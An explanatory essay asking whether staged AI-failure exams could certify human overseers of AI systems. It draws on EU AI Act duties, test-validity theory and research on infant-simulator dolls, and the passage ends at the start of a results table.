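# Can simulated incidents certify people to oversee AI systems?

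## What a certificate based on simulated incidents would claim

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person, called an overseer, to watch an AI system at work and correct, override or stop it when needed. Hospitals, employers and public offices that use AI to read scans, sort job applications or decide benefit claims often already have overseers, under various titles. European Union law will soon require them for many of these systems, but it does not include a test for whether someone is good at the work.

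Other professions that must be ready for rare emergencies use simulations to test people. Airlines put pilots through staged engine failures, and medical schools have students examine actors who play patients. Examiners could test people who oversee AI in the same way. A candidate would supervise a simulated AI system while the examiners made it fail in planned ways and scored the candidate's response. Anyone with a high enough score would receive a certificate, a formal decision that the holder may supervise a live system. The certificate would depend on the large claim that a person's conduct during an afternoon of staged failures shows how that person will act months later, when a real failure happens without warning.

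In medicine, simulation lets examiners give every candidate the same task and include rare conditions without risk to a patient, as Cook and Hatala (2016) point out in *Validation of educational assessments*. Simulation is attractive for testing AI overseers for the same reasons. An employer who waited for real failures to find out which overseers catch them would learn slowly, and the public would be harmed in the meantime.

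### Four steps of oversight

A town office might use an AI system to decide applications for heating aid from poor households. The system compares each household's income with a limit, then approves or refuses the application. If the pension fund changed its form so that the box for the monthly pension now held the yearly sum, the system could treat that sum as monthly and refuse pensioners who are entitled to the aid.

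The overseer first has to *notice* that something is wrong, perhaps because refusals among people over 70 have tripled in a week. They then have to *diagnose* the problem by opening a few of the refused files, seeing pensions of 14,000 euros a month, and tracing those figures to the new form. Next they have to *decide* what to do. Halting the whole system would protect the pensioners but delay payment to everyone else. Leaving it on and handling pensioners by hand would be slower for the staff and might miss others affected by the same fault. Finally, the overseer has to *intervene*, here by changing the setting, holding back the refusal letters and telling the software company.

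A person can fail at any of these steps and do well at the rest. Someone may notice the jump in refusals but attribute it to a mild winter, or understand the fault but not know how to stop the letters. A single score for "oversight" would hide these differences, so it would be better to score each step separately.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in computer science, psychology and law, uses a coarser division into monitoring and intervening. It also separates the overseer who corrects individual outputs in real time from the developer who looks for trends over weeks and the compliance officer who enforces rules. A test built on staged failures suits the real-time job best. A different test would be needed for the developer's job of finding a slow decline in a system's accuracy across thousands of cases. The paper lists "Who is qualified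 to perform this oversight?" among the field's open questions.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. The heating-aid system would very likely be one, because Annex III of the Act lists decisions on essential public benefits as high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement does not change a system's classification, so the office's overseer would not exempt the heating-aid system.

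Two articles of the Act concern overseers. The first, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers the system's design, which is the responsibility of the provider, the company that makes it. The provider must deliver a system that lets overseers understand its limits and watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. These abilities correspond closely to noticing, diagnosing, deciding and intervening. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. This bias can impair any of the four steps, but it probably does the most harm to noticing, because overseers can't diagnose a fault they haven't noticed.

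Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which in the example is the town office. Under paragraph 2, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define these words or require a minimum number of hours or an exam. Paragraph 3 lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. In practice, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

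A certificate could help with only part of that list. An examiner can try to measure a person's competence, but authority and support come from the employer. If the office manager forbids anyone to hold back letters without a signature from above, even an excellent overseer can't stop the refusals alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

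Legislators have also postponed the duties, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to its recitals, the reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. A system already on the market before its date stays outside the duties until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the town office had bought its software in 2026 and never altered it, the office could have until then.

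The amendment softened the duty in Article 4 on "AI literacy", meaning general knowledge about AI among staff. Companies must now take measures to support it, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The amendment did not change the wording on competence in Article 26, which still requires the particular people who oversee an AI system to have the *necessary* competence, so companies cannot assume that a short course for all employees is enough for overseers.

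Guidance on what "necessary" means is still to come. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on Article 26, but the draft the Commission released on 19 May 2026 was about which systems count as high-risk, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. That draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers will follow, and that such guidelines are not binding. No draft of these later guidelines seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has filled some of the gap with its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which is also non-binding and uses an automatic system for granting aid as one of its two examples.

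The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft European technical standard on oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents includes testing for automation bias, training material for overseers, and the functions an overseer needs to disregard, override or reverse an output. Competency appears in only one heading, which concerns the people who check matches made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. In most cases, the Act requires two competent people to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it, which is stricter than its rules for other outputs. An international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in preparation.

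Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do, but the Act does not specify what level of ability is enough. McClune (2026), in the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says how to meet the oversight duty or who the overseer is. The complaint is fair about competence, but it goes too far as a description of the whole law.

### Certificates on sale

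Several bodies sell AI certificates, which certify different things. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional credential, and ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers Advanced in AI Audit. Both rest on multiple-choice exams about laws, standards, risks and good practice. People who pass have shown knowledge that an overseer needs, but they have not had to find a fault in a running system. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, go to organisations, and the AI Act's conformity certificates go to systems, so neither kind certifies the people who oversee AI systems.

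European standard-setters have drafted *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), which covers individuals in a role related to AI oversight. An ethicist advises on whether and how to use a system, and can do that job well without ever having to stop a system within an hour.

None of the certificates named here tests supervision itself. Some employers may test their own staff with staged failures, but outsiders would be unlikely to know. A public certificate that tested supervision this way would therefore be new, and its makers could not rely on evidence from the exams already on sale.

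### What the score would count

Suppose the examiners build a simulated version of the heating-aid system and show each candidate 200 of its decisions, 20 of them wrong. To measure noticing, they need two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong decisions that a person flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct decisions that the person flags. Anna flags 16 of the 20 wrong decisions and 18 of the 180 correct ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. Boris flags 19 of the wrong decisions and 54 of the correct ones, so his hit rate is 95% and his false-alarm rate is 30%.

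If the examiners count only hits, Boris wins. But a candidate who flagged everything would score 100% on hits while having examined nothing. Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell failures from normal cases from how ready they are to raise the alarm. The usual measure of telling them apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Anna's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Boris's is 1.64 + 0.52, or about 2.2. They are almost equally good at seeing the difference between a right decision and a wrong one, and Boris is simply quicker to flag.

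Whether the office should prefer Anna or Boris depends on its live caseload. If it handles 10,000 applications a year and 20 decisions are wrong, then at the rates from the test, Anna would catch 16 failures and raise about 1,000 false alarms, while Boris would catch 19 and raise about 3,000. At ten minutes per false alarm, choosing Boris would add about 330 hours of work, which may or may not be worth it to protect three more households' heating. This assumes that both keep their rates when failures are fifty times rarer than in the test, which is doubtful.

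### From the score to the certificate

Test designers use *validity* to mean how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and its results correlate strongly with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because it leads to needless biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. It remains useful for monitoring prostate cancer that doctors have already found and treated. Cook and Hatala add that calling a test "validated" means only that somebody has collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

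The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the reasoning from a performance to a decision into four inferences, each of which can fail. Cook and Hatala apply this framework to medical simulators, and it fits the heating-aid test equally well.

*Scoring* is the inference from behaviour to score. The simulator's log shows that a candidate pressed "stop" after six minutes, but not whether the candidate understood the fault or panicked. Another candidate spent those six minutes on the phone to the pension fund, which was the right thing to do, but the log didn't record it. To support the inference, examiners can have two people score the same recording independently and see whether they agree.

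*Generalisation* is the inference from this score to the scores the candidate would have earned on other scenarios. Six staged failures are a small sample of what can go wrong. If four of them involve a changed form, a candidate with years in the post room may score well and still not know how to respond when the system starts to treat applicants from one district more harshly. The test therefore needs enough scenarios, planned to cover a range of failures, and a check on whether people who do well on one half also do well on the other.

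*Extrapolation* is the inference from performance in scenarios to performance in live work. A certificate for overseers would need the most evidence for this step. A candidate in a test knows that something will go wrong within hours, whereas an overseer at work may wait months for a failure while handling interruptions and a backlog. People also behave differently when no examiner is watching. McClune recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models lost that job for having AI do the grading. They were teaching a model, not guarding a live system, so the parallel is loose, but a supervised exam would not have revealed the habit. A lifelike simulator is not enough to show that performance will carry over to live work. Cook and Hatala discourage the term "face validity", which often refers to superficial resemblance, and compare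 relying on such resemblance to judging a car's speed by its colour.

The direct evidence for extrapolation comes from comparing test scores with a *criterion*, a measure of real performance such as the share of live failures that each overseer caught in the following year. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If *r* is 1, a plot of the criterion against test scores puts every overseer exactly on a rising straight line. If *r* is 0, there is no straight-line relation, and if it is negative, overseers with better scores tend to do worse at work. When the criterion is measured after the test, *r* indicates the test's *predictive validity*.

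Moderate values of r are easy to overrate. Suppose that scores and live performance both follow a bell curve, and that examiners certify the better half of the candidates. The share of certificate holders who will also be in the better half at work is then ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. This share is 50% when r = 0, which is no better than chance. It rises to about 60% when r = 0.3, two thirds when r = 0.5, and only about 80% when r = 0.8.

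Correlation also reflects only how overseers compare with one another, not how well any of them performs. If every overseer caught half as large a share of failures at work as in the simulator, r would be 1, and a pass mark of 80% would admit people who catch only 40% at work. An employer could still use the scores to choose the best of ten applicants. But a certificate is meant to show that its holder is good enough, so its makers need the live hit and false-alarm rates as well as the correlation.

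The *decision* is the inference from live performance to certification. Even if the score predicted live performance perfectly, someone would have to choose a pass mark and take responsibility for the capable people it fails and the weak ones it passes. The effects of having a certificate at all also matter. An office with a certified overseer might check the software less carefully than before, which would leave pensioners worse off than if the certificate had never existed.

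Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for missing evidence for another. Cook and Hatala write that test makers with plenty of data showing that scores are consistent still need to ask about the test's content and consequences. They advise test makers to write down their assumptions beforehand, rank them by how doubtful they are, and begin with the most doubtful. Medicine has had far longer than AI oversight to develop simulation-based tests. Even so, a 2013 review they mention found more than 400 studies of such tests in the health professions, and serious, frequent shortcomings in the evidence behind them.

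### Measuring, training and changing attitudes

People use simulators for different purposes but tend to argue as if success at one purpose meant success at the others. They may use a simulator to *measure* what a person can already do, to *train* the person to do more, or to *change attitudes*, for instance to make staff warier of a machine they trust too much. Infant simulators, lifelike dolls that cry for care, have served all three purposes. Researchers have used them to score people's caregiving, and schools have given them to teenagers both to teach baby care and to discourage early parenthood.

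Each purpose needs different evidence. Measurement needs the comparison with a criterion described above. For training, researchers have to compare the live work of people who practised on the simulator with that of similar people who did not, preferably after assigning people to the two groups at random. Using a skill learned in the simulator in live work is called *transfer*. The comparison for attitudes is similar, but people can change their answers on a questionnaire without changing their behaviour.

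The purposes can also conflict. Trainers often have people repeat an exercise until they reach a target score. That may be excellent teaching, but everyone ends up with the same score, so the examiner can no longer tell them apart. If the exam then reuses the course scenarios, a pass may show little more than that the person remembers them.

A change of attitude is the easiest to mistake for skill. Anna might spend a day on a drill in which the heating-aid system fails every few minutes, and come back to the office suspicious of everything it does. Her hit rate would rise from 80% to 95%, which would delight her employer, but her false-alarm rate would also rise from 10% to 30%. She would now be responding like Boris, and would be hardly any better than before at telling a wrong refusal from a right one.

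## Infant simulators as a measure of caregiving

The American company Realityworks makes the best-known infant simulator, a doll called the RealCare Baby, formerly Baby Think It Over. It has the size and weight of a baby up to three months old. In a test, the doll stands in for the person the candidate will later be responsible for, much as the simulated heating-aid system stands in for the live one. Researchers have watched some parents with the doll and also with their own baby. The results bear on extrapolation, the step from simulated to real performance.

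### What the doll records

Whiting, Petty and colleagues (2021), nursing and social-work researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, tried the RealCare Baby themselves before giving it to anyone else. The operator uses a laptop to set the doll to an easy, moderate, difficult or random programme. At the programmed times, the doll whimpers and then cries loudly. The carer finds out by trial and error whether it needs a feed, a burp, rocking or a clean nappy. Before each attempt, the carer taps an electronic bracelet on the doll's shoulder so that the software can identify who is giving the care. If the care is right, the doll gurgles and goes quiet.

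Afterwards the software produces a report that covers "proper care" (feeding, burping, rocking and nappy changes) and "mishandling" (shaking, rough handling, poor head support and holding the doll in the wrong position) and gives an overall percentage.

The four researchers each looked after the doll for two eight-hour sessions. One session scored 100%, another scored 0%, and the rest scored between 48% and 79%. The researchers doubted that the doll had recorded the 0% session properly, and noted that the bracelet has to be in the right position before care begins. One of them had tried to feed the doll, but the bracelet would not scan. A social worker who saw only the report could not tell whether the carer had missed a feed or the bracelet had failed to register it. The log can therefore give the wrong score for care of the doll, whether or not such scores predict care of a real baby.

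The percentage score also leaves out much of what people mean by good care. The doll does not respond to voices or gentle touch, so a carer who sings to it could get the same score as one who feeds it in silence while watching television.

Parenting researchers mostly film the carer instead and have trained raters score the video. They usually use the Ainsworth Sensitivity Scale, which runs from 1 (insensitive) to 9 (highly sensitive). *Navigating Stress* (Spencer, Bos and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity as perceiving a child's signals, interpreting them and responding promptly and adequately. This is close to the noticing, diagnosing and intervening expected of an AI overseer. Raters can give credit for a sensible attempt that fails, which matters because researchers often program the doll so that nothing calms it.

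Kaźmierczak, Pawlicka and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do Couples Care When They Are Expecting Their First Child?*, filmed 111 Polish couples with a doll that cried for seven minutes out of ten. A score of 7 or more meant that the "baby" received prompt, adequate and well-rounded care most of the time. The average was about 5.5, so a pass mark of 7 would have failed most of these healthy, mostly well-educated couples. Each couple also received a single joint score, which would not help an assessor certify one partner individually.

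Raters also make errors. Researchers measure agreement between raters with a coefficient that equals 1 when all raters give identical scores. Kaźmierczak and colleagues reported an average of 0.94. In a Dutch trial of expectant fathers, the coefficients for doll videos ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, so between a fifth and a third of the variation in scores came from the raters. Good rating takes training and many hours of video, so it costs far more than a log.

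### The Leiden assessment

Babies differ in how much they demand, which makes it hard to compare parents by watching them at home. The mother of a calm baby may look more skilled than the mother of one who screams all evening. Psychologists at Leiden University in the Netherlands developed the Leiden Infant Simulator Sensitivity Assessment (LISSA) to observe every carer with the same simulated baby.

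Their first study, published in 2013, involved 181 female students. Each woman took care of the doll for two evenings, then cared for it in a 30-minute laboratory session while other tasks increasingly competed for her attention. The doll began by fussing. It cried harder if she did nothing or gave the wrong care, and calmed down if she gave the right care. Raters scored her behaviour in the laboratory on the Ainsworth scale.

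The women's ratings covered the whole scale from 1 to 9, so the test separated people. Ratings were stable between free play and the periods with competing demands, which is some evidence that they generalise, though only across two parts of one session. Women with low ratings generally intended harsher responses in a separate computer task that used recorded crying.

Sensitivity was unrelated to the women's own reports of how well they had cared for the doll. Perhaps those who did badly did not realise it. The women may also have been thinking of the two evenings at home, which the raters had not seen, or of feeds and nappies rather than timing and tone. In any of these cases, an examiner could not replace the raters with a cheaper questionnaire. The ratings were also unrelated to the tendency to give socially desirable answers, which makes it less likely that women scored well simply because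 they wanted to look good.

The work described above did not involve real babies. In *The Leiden Infant Simulator Sensitivity Assessment (LISSA)*, Bakermans-Kranenburg, Alink and colleagues (2015) observed 34 mothers with the doll and during free play with their own child. Raters scored the two situations independently, and the scores correlated at r = 0.53. The mothers' descriptions of their child's temperament did not change the result.

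With only 34 mothers, the figure is imprecise. The usual way to see how imprecise is Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity z that roughly follows a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = 0.59, with a standard error of 1/√(34 − 3) = 0.18.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.24 and 0.94, which convert back to a 95% confidence interval for r of about 0.23 to 0.74. If both ratings follow a bell curve and r is 0.53, a mother rated in the better half with the doll has a 68% chance of being in the better half with her own child. That chance would be 57% if r were 0.23 and 77% if r were 0.74.

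These women were already mothers when they were tested with the doll, so the study shows that the doll captures something of how a mother already behaves with her child, but not that a score taken before the birth predicts how someone will behave after it. Later papers have nevertheless relied heavily on the study. Kaźmierczak and colleagues cite the 0.53 as support for using the doll with couples who had no children, and Sinisalo, Bakermans‐Kranenburg and Peltola (2022), in *Hormonal and behavioral responses to an infant simulator in women*, call the simulator a "validated" method for studying parents and nonparents.

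Spencer and colleagues used the doll to test whether sudden stress makes care worse. They had 63 young women prepare and give a job-interview speech to a cold, distant committee member, then interrupted them during a hard sum, which they expected to resume, to look after a crying doll for ten minutes. Another 67 had a friendly chat about holidays and played a game before they looked after the doll. The stressed group's care was not rated significantly lower. Sudden stress may do little harm to care, or a ten-minute rating may be too coarse to detect the harm, and the researchers call for more sensitive instruments. They had excluded students of education and similar subjects, who might have come across the doll on their courses. That precaution is simple in research, but a certificate could not rely on it because candidates would practise.

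### From the doll to the parent's own baby

A test for future carers has to work before they have anyone to care for. Buisman, Alyousefi-van Dijk and colleagues (2022), in *Fathers' sensitive parenting enhanced by prenatal video-feedback*, observed 73 Dutch men before and after the birth of their first child. During the pregnancy, each man spent ten minutes with a RealCare Baby doll in a room with toys, a bottle, a nappy and a computer on which he could check his e-mail. Whatever he did, the doll was quiet for three minutes, cried for five and was quiet for two. About nine weeks after the birth, the researchers filmed each father at home playing with his baby for ten minutes, half the time with toys and half without. Separate teams of raters scored the two sets of videos on the Ainsworth scale.

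If the fathers had ranked similarly in both ratings, most of the variation would have come from lasting differences between them. The researchers' statistical model estimated the variance between fathers at 0.16 and the remaining variance at 2.71, so lasting differences accounted for 0.16/(0.16 + 2.71), or about 6%, of the total. With two ratings per father, this share is roughly the correlation between the ratings, which means a father's rating with the doll barely predicted his later rating with his baby.

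This result is weaker evidence against the doll than it looks, because the trial was not a clean test of prediction. The researchers were evaluating a programme for fathers, and they randomly assigned 39 of the men to it and the other 34 to phone calls about the pregnancy. In three sessions, the men in the programme talked to the unborn baby and massaged it through the mother's abdomen while watching it on ultrasound, and a trainer commented on what the baby did. Their average rating rose from 5.34 with the doll to 5.94 with the baby, while the phone group's fell from 6.11 to 5.56.

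Opposite shifts like these lower the 6% share. Allowing for them in the model, though, raised the variance between fathers only to 0.22 and lowered the remaining variance to 2.56, for a share of 8%. So the programme's average effect explains little of the poor agreement. The programme could still have changed the fathers' ranking by helping some much more than others. The correlation among the 34 men in the phone group would be the best check on that. The article puts its correlations in a supplement and does not discuss the one between doll and baby.

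Disagreement among raters cannot explain much either. Their agreement coefficients were roughly 0.7 for both sets of videos, so if the fathers had behaved identically on both occasions, their ratings would have correlated at about 0.7.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. A doll that nobody can soothe tests whether a man stays patient and keeps trying when nothing works, while free play with a contented baby tests whether he follows the baby's gaze and knows when to stop. Someone may well be good at one and poor at the other, just as an overseer who is calm in an emergency may be careless on a quiet day. The 34 mothers, by contrast, had a doll that responded to care.

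Buisman and colleagues argue that the doll and the baby measured the same thing, and they cite the mothers' 0.53 as evidence. Their figures give this claim little support, yet their conclusion about the programme partly depends on it. With their own babies, fathers in the programme averaged 5.94 and the other fathers 5.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The programme appears to work largely because its fathers had started from a lower rating with the doll. If the doll measures something else, the rise from 5.34 with the doll to 5.94 with the baby doesn't show that these fathers improved.

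A correlation of 0.08 among the 70 fathers with both ratings would have a confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.31, which barely overlaps with the mothers' interval.

Another Dutch project used a simulated task and a real one that were more alike. In *Prenatal and postnatal cortisol and testosterone are related to parental caregiving quality*, Bos, Hechler and colleagues describe how 86 expectant mothers and 56 of their partners each spent 15 minutes with an inconsolable doll. An experimenter first showed them that a bottle calmed it, but they did not know that the doll responded only to a chip the experimenter wore. When their baby was about seven weeks old, the parents were filmed undressing it, changing its nappy and dressing it again. Babies often fuss during a change, so the second task had some of the strain of the first, although the researchers filmed only when the baby was not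 very upset. Raters scored both tasks on the same nine-point scales.

Bos and colleagues used these recordings to study hormones. Members of the team also reported, apparently from the same families, that both mothers and fathers who took better care of the doll took better care of their own baby. This is the most direct evidence that care of a doll predicts anything about later parenting. But the families were healthy and at low risk, and an average link in such a group can be far too weak to judge an individual parent by.

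Caring for the doll may not affect the body in quite the same way as caring for a baby. Sinisalo and colleagues, reviewing the results of Bos and colleagues, note that the women's cortisol, a stress hormone, rose after the doll session during pregnancy but fell after they later looked after their own infant. The difference suggests that 15 minutes of crying that nobody can stop is more stressful than changing a nappy. It does not make the doll a bad test, because cortisol was unrelated to the quality of the mothers' care.

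*The Inconsolable Doll Task* used a more distant criterion, the child's cognitive development at 18 months. Shai sought to predict it from how expectant couples worked together while a doll would not stop crying. A child's development matters more to society than a rating of ten minutes' play, but genes, childcare and illness also affect it, so even a perfect measure of parental care would predict it only partly.

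### Dolls in child-protection cases

Social workers sometimes have to judge before a birth whether the parents will be able to look after the child. A doll seems well suited to this, since it lets them watch the parents without putting a baby at risk. In 2019 two groups that commissioned health services in Hertfordshire, England, asked for a study of such parents. Whiting, Littlechild and Petty reported in their study plan, *Evaluating the use of simulation dolls to assess parenting capacity*, that a literature search had found 14 papers, which were about people with dementia, teenagers' attitudes to pregnancy, medical students, and students with intellectual disabilities. They found no earlier study of dolls with expectant parents whose unborn child was the subject of a safeguarding concern, the British term for a worry that a child may come to harm.

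They planned to lend a doll for about a week to 10 to 20 such parents, interview them afterwards and summarise the doll's logs with averages and ranges. The title refers to *assessing* parenting capacity, but the stated aim was to evaluate the doll's use in *developing* it, so the plan mixed measurement with training. They did not plan to compare the results with the parents' later care of the baby, so even complete results could not have shown a court whether a low score predicted poor care.

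The study never took place in that form. The team paused it because of Covid-19 and because trying the doll themselves had made them more concerned about how vulnerable the parents were, according to *Gaining an empathetic insight into parenting*, a project page from NIHR ARC East of England, a regional health-research partnership. One of the researchers, a professor of social work, had felt "rather a failure" when he could not calm the doll in his garden, and worried about what the neighbours were thinking. A parent who feared losing a child would have had much more at stake. The team decided to begin with interviews alone, because parents might feel judged by the numbers.

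They then turned to other groups. *Gaining an Empathetic Insight into Parenting* (Whiting, Petty and colleagues) reports interviews with 21 social-work and nursing students who had looked after a doll. Many said they now understood parents better. In the summer of 2023, according to a BMJ blog post by the team, they lent dolls to six first-time expectant parents. These parents described the experience as good preparation, but the team had recruited them through social media and the university, not through social services. The latest publication, *Gaining an empathetic insight into parenting using infant simulation dolls* (Petty, Whiting and Roberts, 2025), is a survey of 18 nursing students. The question that the health service paid to have answered in 2019 still seems to be open.

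Courts and professional bodies also seem to have published no guidance on how much weight to give such a score. Individual assessors may, however, use dolls without publishing what they do.

The score would cover only part of what social workers have to judge. Norlin and Randell (2022), in *Social workers' perceptions of assessing the parental capacity of parents*, held group interviews with twelve social workers in Sweden, where the official framework covers basic care, stimulation and guidance, emotional accessibility and safety. They distinguish parental *ability*, managing for a short time under particular circumstances, from parental *capacity*, managing well enough over the long term. A week with a doll can at most show ability. The social workers found it hardest to decide what is good enough, and a percentage score does not settle that.

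### What would justify removing a child

Suppose social workers lend the doll to 100 expectant parents and treat the ten lowest scores as a warning. If we generously assume that the mothers' correlation of 0.53 holds for these parents and that scores follow a bell curve, three or four of those ten would later be among the ten parents who gave their babies the least sensitive care. The test would wrongly flag the other six or seven and miss as many parents who did belong in that group. Over the confidence interval, the number correctly flagged ranges from about two to five. Choosing ten parents at random would correctly flag one on average.

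Scoring in the lowest tenth also doesn't make a parent dangerous. The least sensitive tenth of well-supported parents may be perfectly adequate, while many more than a tenth of parents who struggle with addiction or violence at home may need help. Social workers would need to know how often parents with a given score go on to neglect or injure a child, and no study of the doll has measured that. The closest evidence is indirect. Kaźmierczak and colleagues asked their couples about abuse in their own childhood, which other research has linked to harsher parenting, and found no correlation between that abuse and how sensitively they treated the doll. However, few of these couples reported frequent abuse, so the result is weak evidence about families in which it was severe.

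Better evidence would have to come from parents like those who come before the courts. Researchers would lend them the doll during pregnancy, keep the scores from social workers and judges, and later compare the scores with what happened to the children. The scores would need to stay secret because if a low score led to a child's removal, nobody would find out how that parent would have coped. An employer who turned away everyone who failed a test for AI overseers would likewise never learn how those people would have done the job. Even with secret scores, some outcomes would be missing in child protection, because courts would still remove some children for other reasons, as they should.

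The score would then have to add something to what the social workers already knew. They can ask about drinking, violence, money and whether grandparents live nearby, none of which the doll's log records. They would also have to rule out equipment trouble as the cause of a low score. Norlin and Randell point out that the authorities already place children of parents with intellectual disabilities in care more often than other children. A test that depends on tapping a bracelet correctly before every feed could count against those parents, even though caring for a real baby doesn't require that skill.

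If the research went well, a low score might reasonably become one piece of evidence among several, but it would not be enough alone at anything like the correlations found so far. Less evidence is needed to offer a parent with a low score a few extra visits from a nurse, because a mistake there would waste an afternoon rather than break up a family.

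## School programmes and the Western Australian trial

Most people who have looked after an infant simulator were teenagers whose schools hoped that a weekend with a crying doll would persuade them to put off having children. The schools had little interest in finding out who would make a good parent. *Robotic 'Infant Simulators' Actually Promote Teen Pregnancy, Study Finds* (Herold, 2017) cites a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation which found that two-thirds of US school districts buy some kind of infant simulator, and that the Realityworks doll had reached more than six million students.

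Researchers in Western Australia ran a large randomised trial of such a programme and followed the girls until they were 20. Girls who had looked after a doll were more likely to become pregnant than those who had not. The reliability of this result matters to anyone who plans to put overseers through staged failures, because it suggests that a realistic exercise can do harm.

### The theory behind the doll

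The American school programme built around the doll shared its old name, Baby Think It Over. Realityworks argued on the Horizons Solutions Site that "reality is the best teacher" and that teenagers who have had a taste of parenting can think back to it when they face a life-changing decision. Barclay (2016), a British family doctor, says more bluntly in *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies* that the doll should intrude on a girl's social life and freedom enough to deter her from risking conception.

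For the programme to work, a girl has to find caring for the doll harder than she expected and believe that a real baby would be much the same. The experience then has to make her want to wait before having a baby. Years later, she has to remember that wish and act on it when she makes decisions about sex and contraception.

*Does mothering a doll change teens' thoughts about pregnancy?* (Kralewski and Stevens-Simon, 2000) tested the early steps with 109 girls at an American middle school. The girls kept the doll for three days and two nights and answered questions before and after. On average, the sixth graders, aged about 11 or 12, found caring for the doll no harder than they had expected, and the eighth graders found it easier than expected. Only 32 of the 109 thought that caring for a real baby would be like caring for the doll. Thirteen girls wanted to be teenage parents beforehand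 and sixteen did afterwards. These results give no sign that the doll deterred the girls, though an increase of three, with no comparison group, is not evidence that it encouraged them.

The evidence that teenagers remember the experience is stronger. Didion and Gatzke (2004), in *The Baby Think It Over™ Experience to Prevent Teen Pregnancy*, questioned 11th graders who had looked after the doll two or three years earlier. The students described the experience vividly and talked with some insight about a parent's responsibilities. But remembering the experience does not necessarily prevent pregnancy.

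Other early studies had mixed results on whether the doll changed attitudes, and most were small and short. Hillman's doctoral study, *The Effectiveness of an Infant Simulator as a Deterrent to Teen Pregnancy* (2000), did look at pregnancies. She followed 221 students for three to five years and concluded that the doll had delayed pregnancy by up to a year. However, she could not track abortions, and her sample was small. If 11% of the students became pregnant, as in the comparison group of the later Australian trial, there would have been only about 24 pregnancies.

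### How the trial worked

Health workers in Perth, Western Australia, had adapted the American programme and called their version Virtual Infant Parenting. In 1997 they tried it with 300 teenagers they considered at high risk. In questionnaires one week and three months later, the participants were enthusiastic and inclined towards delaying pregnancy. School nurses wanted to expand the programme. Sally Brinkman, then an epidemiologist at the local health service, told Teacher magazine's *Infant simulators and teenage pregnancy* that she and her colleagues were uncomfortable buying more dolls without any long-term evidence. They therefore expanded the programme as a randomised trial.

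Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues (2016) report the trial's results in *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*. Of 66 eligible schools, 57 joined, and a researcher who did not know the schools' identities used random numbers to assign them to two groups. In 28 schools, 1,267 girls aged 13 to 15 took part in the programme between 2003 and 2006. In the other 29 schools, 1,567 girls had only the usual health lessons.

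The researchers assigned whole schools because pupils in the pilot had held sleepovers with their dolls, as they explain in their plan for the trial, *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* (Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, 2010). If only some girls in a school had been given a doll, the rest would have shared the experience. The drawback is that girls at the same school tend to resemble one another, so each extra girl adds less information than she would in a trial that assigned girls one by one. With *m* girls per school and a similarity of *ρ* between them, the researchers needed a sample larger by the factor

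1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.02 ≈ 2.

By that estimate, the 2,834 girls provided about as much statistical information as 1,400 individually assigned girls would have, which is still far more than the number in any earlier study of the doll.

Each girl in the programme had four 40-minute sessions with a school nurse in a group of four or five. The sessions covered contraception, drugs, nutrition and the care of the doll. She worked through a workbook and watched a half-hour documentary in which teenage mothers talked about the joys and difficulties of their lives. On Friday she named the doll, "her baby", and took it home. For 64 hours it behaved like a six-week-old and responded only to her, because of a bracelet strapped to her wrist. On Monday morning the nurse reviewed a printed record of her care with her and gave her a "Certificate of Achievement" for taking part, which did not depend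 on a pass mark.

The researchers then followed the girls through hospital and abortion-clinic records, where they expected to find more than 95% of the births and abortions in the state. The main result therefore did not depend on the girls answering further questions or telling the truth.

### What happened to the girls

| Outcome before age 20 | Doll programme (1,267 girls) | Usual lessons (1,567 girls) |
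|---|---|---|
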